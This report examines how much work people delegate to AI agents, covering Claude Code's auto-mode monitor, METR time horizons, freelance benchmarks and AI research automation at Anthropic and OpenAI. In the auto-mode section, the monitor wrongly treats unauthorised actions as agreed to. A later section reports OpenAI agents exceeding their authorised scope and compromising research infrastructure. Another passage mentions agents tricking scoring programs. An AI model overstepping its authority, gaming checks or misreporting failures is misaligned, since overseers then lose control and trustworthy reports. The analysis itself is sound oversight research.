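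Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. That model blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

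The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check blocked 89 per cent. Readers can work out the full comparison from the totals and overlaps that Anthropic reports.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the check allowed it, the two together would stop 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's, so they were worse at catching the commands that the check missed than the ones it caught.

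This is technically synergy in stopping dangerous commands, but the gain is very small for the work involved. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds on every prompt. Users would then spend about 244 hours answering some 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check would have allowed. That might be worth doing if the command would have deleted a company's customer records, but asking a person only about actions that could do that much damage would take less time.

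Users might also pay more attention to each prompt if they saw fewer. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check did equally well throughout. The decline fits the research on vigilance that Bainbridge described. But part of it may occur because testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, and so may be more common among those who reach 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session.

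### How far the tests support auto mode

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that users could safely leave its agents running for longer. The testers also had little to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own database than if it were part of a practice project. But after months of approving harmless commands, she might check less carefully than a tester does in a single session. The 13.6 per cent figure may therefore not reflect how people review commands at work, and it is weak evidence about specialists who have set aside time to check a risky change.

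Users need to know how often a check blocks harmless commands as well as how often it blocks dangerous ones, because a check that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier version of its check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. At that rate, a session of 500 harmless actions would contain about two false alarms.

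The earlier version also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something its user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

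Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

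That comparison would favour auto mode only if the systems flagged both kinds of session at similar rates. If they flagged, for example, 380 of every 100,000 manually approved sessions and 1,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, both groups would contain about 24 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, since the keenest users may have adopted it first.

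In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve an action every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he notes that auto mode's check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. Two outside organisations had tested auto mode against such attacks, one commissioned by Anthropic and the other working with it on a pilot, but Anthropic reports no comparison with human reviewers from either. Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on a person or a model noticing a bad command.

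### A new default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had already chosen another setting could keep it. Auto mode remained optional for large organisations at first, and Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Default settings affect how much autonomy users give agents, because many people never change them. Before August, new users approved each action by default, and the rise in automatic approval from 20 to over 40 per cent of sessions partly reflected users eventually changing this setting. New users now start by supervising the agent without approving each action, and must choose to approve actions one by one. Later logs will probably show more autonomy among beginners, even if they trust the agent no more than beginners did in 2025.

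On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It says it used its test results to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published figures apply only to Claude Code. Outside programming, an agent may email a customer or share a spreadsheet, and a user can't undo either by restoring an earlier version of the code.

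The automatic check also screens for harmful actions, not bad work. It might stop the analyst's agent from publishing the company's confidential sales figures. But if the agent counted the same shipment of electric bicycles twice, each action would look harmless, and she would have to find the mistake herself.

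## Longer tasks and whole freelance projects

Before handing over a whole task, the analyst needs to know how likely the agent is to get it right. METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted guide, rose from about one hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Yet when researchers gave agents real freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, shorter than that horizon, the best agent produced acceptable work in only 16 per cent of them.

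### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first pays skilled contractors, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one contractor takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as a four-hour task, because four is the square root of two times eight. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.

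An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff review suspicious runs in case the agent tricked the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the probability of success for each task length. One way to write it is:

log(odds of success) = b × log(H / t)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are even. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

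A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of a given length can still be reliable on some of them. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognise the first group and delegate only those tasks would succeed far more than half the time, but Fügener and colleagues' participants were poor at this kind of sorting even with photographs.

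METR's contractors also start with little knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might finish a "four-hour" task in much less time.

### Growth since 2025

The first four values below come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. They predate a correction METR made in March. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

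| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

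METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that this growth might have sped up in 2024. The estimate depends heavily on the starting year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set | Growth per year, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
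| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Later starting years give shorter doubling times because recent models have improved faster. The choice of tasks also affects the result. Using the larger set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend between them steeper. In a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 58 hours (a week and a half of full-time work) at the slowest of these rates and about 275 hours (almost seven weeks) at the fastest.

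Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the trend in time horizons less than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tested. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two contractors would shift all the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The reanalysis couldn't test whether stronger contractors had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the real trend would be steeper.

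Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the 89-day doubling time probably includes some of this easier growth. The finding gives less reason to discount growth beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

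### The ceiling of the tests

METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate the model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why its interval extends to 66 hours. The larger set contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR warned when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

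*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from METR's expanded tests that November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

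In one of the new tasks, models had to design a test of AI that METR's researchers would find useful. The researchers found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models can therefore improve considerably at a task before anyone would want to delegate it to them.

### From 50 to 80 per cent

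Few people would delegate a day's work with only a 50 per cent chance of success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 per cent reliability was about four hours. That is at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. If the ratio is exactly four, b in the formula equals 1, and the odds of success are the 50 per cent horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then have odds of 2 to 1 on an eight-hour task, or a 67 per cent chance of success.

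The same rule gives the horizon a model would need for higher reliability on an eight-hour task. In the last column, horizons are assumed to double every four months.

| Chance of success on an eight-hour task | 50% horizon needed | Wait after the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | None |
| 80% | 32 hours | 8 months |
| 95% | 152 hours | 17 months |
| 99% | 792 hours | 27 months |

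METR reports similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent and expects the same at higher levels. But it hasn't measured a 99 per cent horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The bottom rows of the table therefore extend the curve well beyond the evidence.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test agents on complete jobs. They collected 550 projects from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240, worth about $144,000 in total. The jobs include architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer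 11.5 hours, but a few long ones raise the average to 28.9 hours.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported the first results, in which the best agent had a rate of 2.5 per cent.

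| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The last three scores date from July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had covered only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 35 accepted projects, so it would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed the other 22.

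Better models account for only part of the increase. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it accepted the work or the budget ran out, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Because Fable 5 costs more to run, its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models. If it had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $930, compared with an average freelance price of about $630. The actual cost may have been lower, but a client would also have had to pay someone to identify the acceptable work.

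Finding it is difficult. When the researchers had an AI judge the work, it scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was flawed. Only someone who opened and inspected the 3D model would have noticed. Using the professional software needed for that is one of the things current agents do worst, so an agent that can't do the job may also be unable to check it.

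The index leaves out projects that involve physical work, direct contact with a client or results that take a long time to judge. Leaving out client contact could make the projects easier, because the brief has to be complete, or harder, because the agent can't show a draft and ask what to change, as a freelancer normally can. A score of 16 per cent for agents working alone doesn't show how well they would do if a client corrected their plans. The mix of jobs will also become outdated. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as clients asked for AI in more kinds of projects.

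### Near-parity on GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as the Remote Labor Index, gave a much more favourable picture. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to construct tasks from their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts in each occupation then compared an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the leading models' work was approaching experts' in quality, and that model scores had improved roughly linearly over time.

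Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, but AI scores near 50 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The type of work is probably the largest reason for the gap. Many GDPval tasks come from desk jobs such as law and accounting and end in a document or spreadsheet, which language models can produce directly. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require the agent to draw, animate, edit sound or build a 3D model. Length probably matters less, because human working time doesn't predict how hard a project in the index is for AI, according to 新智元. For the same reason, a single time horizon would describe these projects poorly.

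GDPval's tasks also state what the professional wants and supply the material. Models scored higher when the researchers gave them more context, which suggests that they would score lower on a real job whose background colleagues know but haven't written down.

Mistakes also matter more in complete projects, because a client may reject the whole job over one bad part, and a project with more parts is more likely to have one. An expert comparing two reports, by contrast, may prefer the better-written one despite a small mistake.

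Epoch AI found a similar difference when it tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the marking criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A draft that meets two-thirds of the criteria may save a colleague some time, but she still has to find and fix the parts that fall short.

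### When an eight-hour task is worth delegating

The earlier calculation of checking cost assumed that a check catches every failure. A more realistic one includes the time to brief the agent and the damage from failures that nobody notices:

expected hours = briefing + checking + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × redoing + m × damage]

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, and m is the share of its failures that the check misses.

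Suppose the analyst needs eight hours to write the competitors chapter of her market report. Briefing the agent takes her half an hour, and checking its chapter takes an hour. If she finds a failure, she spends eight hours writing the chapter herself. She misses one failure in five, and the company eventually loses 40 hours of work to each one she misses. The average loss per failure is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 40 = 14.4 hours.

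At 50 per cent success, delegation takes 1.5 + 0.5 × 14.4 = 8.7 hours on average, so she should write the chapter herself. At 80 per cent, it takes 4.4 hours. The two options take the same time at about 55 per cent. At 50 per cent success, only one attempt in ten fails unnoticed, but these failures account for four of the 8.7 hours.

The next table varies the time she needs to check the work and the damage from an unnoticed failure. The last column converts the break-even success rate into a 50 per cent horizon using the earlier rule of thumb, assuming the chapter resembles METR's tasks.

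| Assumptions | Cost at 50% success | At 80% | At 95% | Break-even success rate | Horizon needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.7 hours | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 55% | 10 hours |
| Checking takes 5 hours | 12.7 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 83% | 38 hours |
| An unnoticed failure costs 200 hours | 24.7 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 86% | 49 hours |
| Both changes | 28.7 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 95% | 140 hours |

The same eight-hour chapter can therefore require a horizon of 10 hours or 140 hours, depending on how easily she can check it and what a mistake would cost. If horizons double every four months, that difference is about 15 months of progress. If briefing the agent and checking its work take eight hours in total, delegation saves her no time even when the agent never fails.

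Checking also wastes time once the agent is reliable enough. If the analyst doesn't check, she misses every failure and loses 40 hours each time, so the expected time is 0.5 + 40 × (1 − p) hours. In the original example, she should stop checking once the agent succeeds more than about 96 per cent of the time. If she would lose 200 hours to an unnoticed failure, she should keep checking until its success rate exceeds 99 per cent.

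These calculations assume that the analyst's own work is perfect, which favours doing it herself. Even a small error rate of her own can reverse the result. If one in 20 of her chapters contains an error that adds 40 hours, working alone takes ten hours on average. Delegating at 50 per cent success takes 9.5, because she writes the chapter herself only when she catches a failure.

The sums also leave out the cost of running the agent. METR has proposed a measure that includes it, called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is cheaper, and above it the person is. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial of the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 on labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, though METR considers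 that figure very uncertain. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents were therefore cost-effective only for small improvements at best, even though they could keep working on larger budgets.

### Extending the trend to real projects

People who expect delegation to spread quickly can point out that time horizons have repeatedly exceeded expectations. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher who had since joined METR wrote that her forecasts for 2026 already looked much too conservative a month after she made them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends outside software, including in self-driving and computer use, though the horizons differed widely.

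If real work is harder than METR's tests by a constant factor, the current trend would close even a hundredfold gap in fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds that the best agent would complete a project grew about 7.5-fold between October 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, the best agent would complete half of the projects by early 2027. If the score instead rose by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 50% around spring 2028. Neither projection deserves much confidence, because each extends a line through only two tests, which had different budgets and methods.

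However, METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can measure. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. This gap could persist because developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

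Naam argues that the gap is growing. He compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. He estimated that the real horizon at 80 per cent success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmarks implied. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

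Some of that gap may reflect whose working time is measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete 84 per cent of three-hour tasks. But the rule predicts 46 per cent if tasks that take an experienced researcher three hours would take a newcomer 19. That sixfold difference is within the up to tenfold difference Naam cites between experts and general programmers. However, OpenAI's newer models probably had longer horizons, which would leave a larger gap to explain.

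OpenAI's success rate on these tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent. By the same rule, that rise corresponds to a horizon doubling about every four and a half months, close to the pace on METR's tests. Naam finds much slower progress at 80 per cent success. Both findings can be true if agents now succeed at some harder work but still often fail at short jobs. That kind of progress would help an analyst who can spot a bad chapter in minutes, but one who needs five hours to check it would still be better off writing it herself.

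## Delegating AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have probably delegated more complex work to agents than any other organisation, and both have published measurements of it. Their staff use agents to help build their next models. Much of this work is programming, but researchers also have to decide which questions to study, which experiments would answer them, and whether the results mean anything.

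### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale's main levels and gives the results for August.

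| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, without AI or with its assistance | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution | None |

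In February, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. At AL4, the analyst would ask for a report on Portugal and supervise while the agent wrote it. At AL5, the agent would determine that the company needed new markets, choose Portugal and act on its own findings.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic reached these figures. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude graders assigned the levels.

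Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Graders who see only written records could give agents too much credit, because agents record everything they do in detail, while a researcher may settle the important question in a conversation that nobody writes down. The July tasks may also include work that staff took on only because agents had made it easy, like the personal apps in Cunningham and Whitfill's example.

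The rise is also steep partly because of where the scale sets the threshold between AL3 and AL4. If Claude could already do nearly enough of many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement would move them all to AL4. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much.

In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed other measures, including the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff. An auditor could check that share in a company's accounts without asking a model to rate anything, although it may also rise because the company buys more computers for reasons unrelated to automation.

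### Claude's next step against the researcher's

Whoever leads a task doesn't necessarily have the better ideas about where an investigation should go. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compared Claude's choices of direction with those of the company's researchers. It used real Claude Code sessions from January to March in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing.

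Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The difference is 13 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 25 if the two results are treated as independent samples.

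These results don't show that Claude has better research judgement, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers make weak moves in a share w of all moments, Claude would win this share overall:

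0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

That exceeds half only if researchers make weak moves more than about 68 per cent of the time.

The judge's hindsight may exaggerate the difference between the two sets. The judge had a record of the researcher's detour failing, but could only predict what would have followed from Claude's suggestion. In the set of strong moves, the same hindsight would favour the researcher.

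A researcher could still benefit from Claude's suggestions if she knew when her own plan was weak. But during a session she doesn't know how it will end, and experiments by Fügener and colleagues showed that people can be very bad at judging which decisions to hand over.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had set September as the deadline almost a year earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

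The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In OpenAI's own data for the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Some of these tasks might have succeeded without the interventions, since people also step in to add a preference or change their minds. An agent that needs two ten-minute corrections on a six-hour task can still save most of a working day. But the researcher has to notice when it needs correcting, which makes it harder to leave the agent alone or run many agents at once.

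By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work people delegate to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, an agent can spend a day on an experiment that a good researcher would not have started.

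OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list to classify what its agents were doing. In January, they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were doing more of every kind of research work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens (small pieces of text) they produced. That is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. However, OpenAI states that people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system.

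### Two rejected papers

Agents can do very well when people have already defined success. In one Anthropic project, agents worked on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

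The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' total working time was ten times that of two people working 40 hours each. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for using the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

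The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches close to the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, many artificial or assembled by hand, and presented the failures as substantive findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with hours and more than half of the model budget left, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

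The agents also had plenty of criticism. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the researchers later found. Across dozens of revisions, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the existing results, when they needed better experiments or a different approach. A supervising researcher might have told them on the second day to start again, but the study didn't test that kind of joint work.

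Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But reviewers disagree most about borderline papers, and neither of the AI's papers was close to acceptance.

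Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.8 or its software caused them. Both companies have since trained stronger models, so the study is better evidence of which parts of research were hardest for agents in mid-2026 than of what agents can't do now.

### How much faster the research goes

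If agents do the engineering but people still supply the judgement, research should speed up by less than the engineering does. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and it regards the newer polls as very weak evidence. From August to October, it examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

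Anthropic had not claimed a sustained doubling of its research speed. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. The equivalent document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speedup at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's estimate is higher, partly because it included unreleased models. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration.

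Infobae reports that METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty, which would mean that AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. By Amdahl's law, Anthropic would get this speed-up if AI made slightly less than half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The staff's figure and METR's are therefore compatible if employees were thinking mainly of the work that AI does best, though they may instead have overestimated.

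The doubling is also consistent with the two rejections, because METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. He added that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

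METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Pauses after agents exceeded their authority

Delegation can shrink as well as grow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their authorised scope in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

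OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, while the rest remained paused. Anthropic paused some of its training environments that summer, and OpenAI paused work again in September.

OpenAI's figures from August show how a company can restrict one model without reducing its research much. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, its strongest model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI limited work with it to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about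 2 per cent.

The pauses didn't stop either company from developing models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for unreleased models in August–September and September–October. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 by the end of November and was publishing a measurement of another internal model. Continued development doesn't show that agents had regained all their lost access by December.

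### Ability and permission

People at both companies still choose the main research problems. Anthropic says this is partly because large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues' study can't show whether agents could choose research questions well, because researchers had already chosen the questions the agents received. OpenAI also gives a policy reason. It wants decisions about self-improving AI to depend on human control and informed democratic choice, which would be a reason to keep people in charge of priorities even if agents became better at setting them.

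People also keep the final judgement of results, and here the evidence suggests more clearly that AI's limited ability is the reason. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found real faults, but reviewers that reject every draft would have agreed with the authors on both papers. A laboratory needs a judge that can also recognise good work. Both companies do delegate some judging. They use models to assess how well their agents perform, and Anthropic also has Claude check proposed code changes for bugs.

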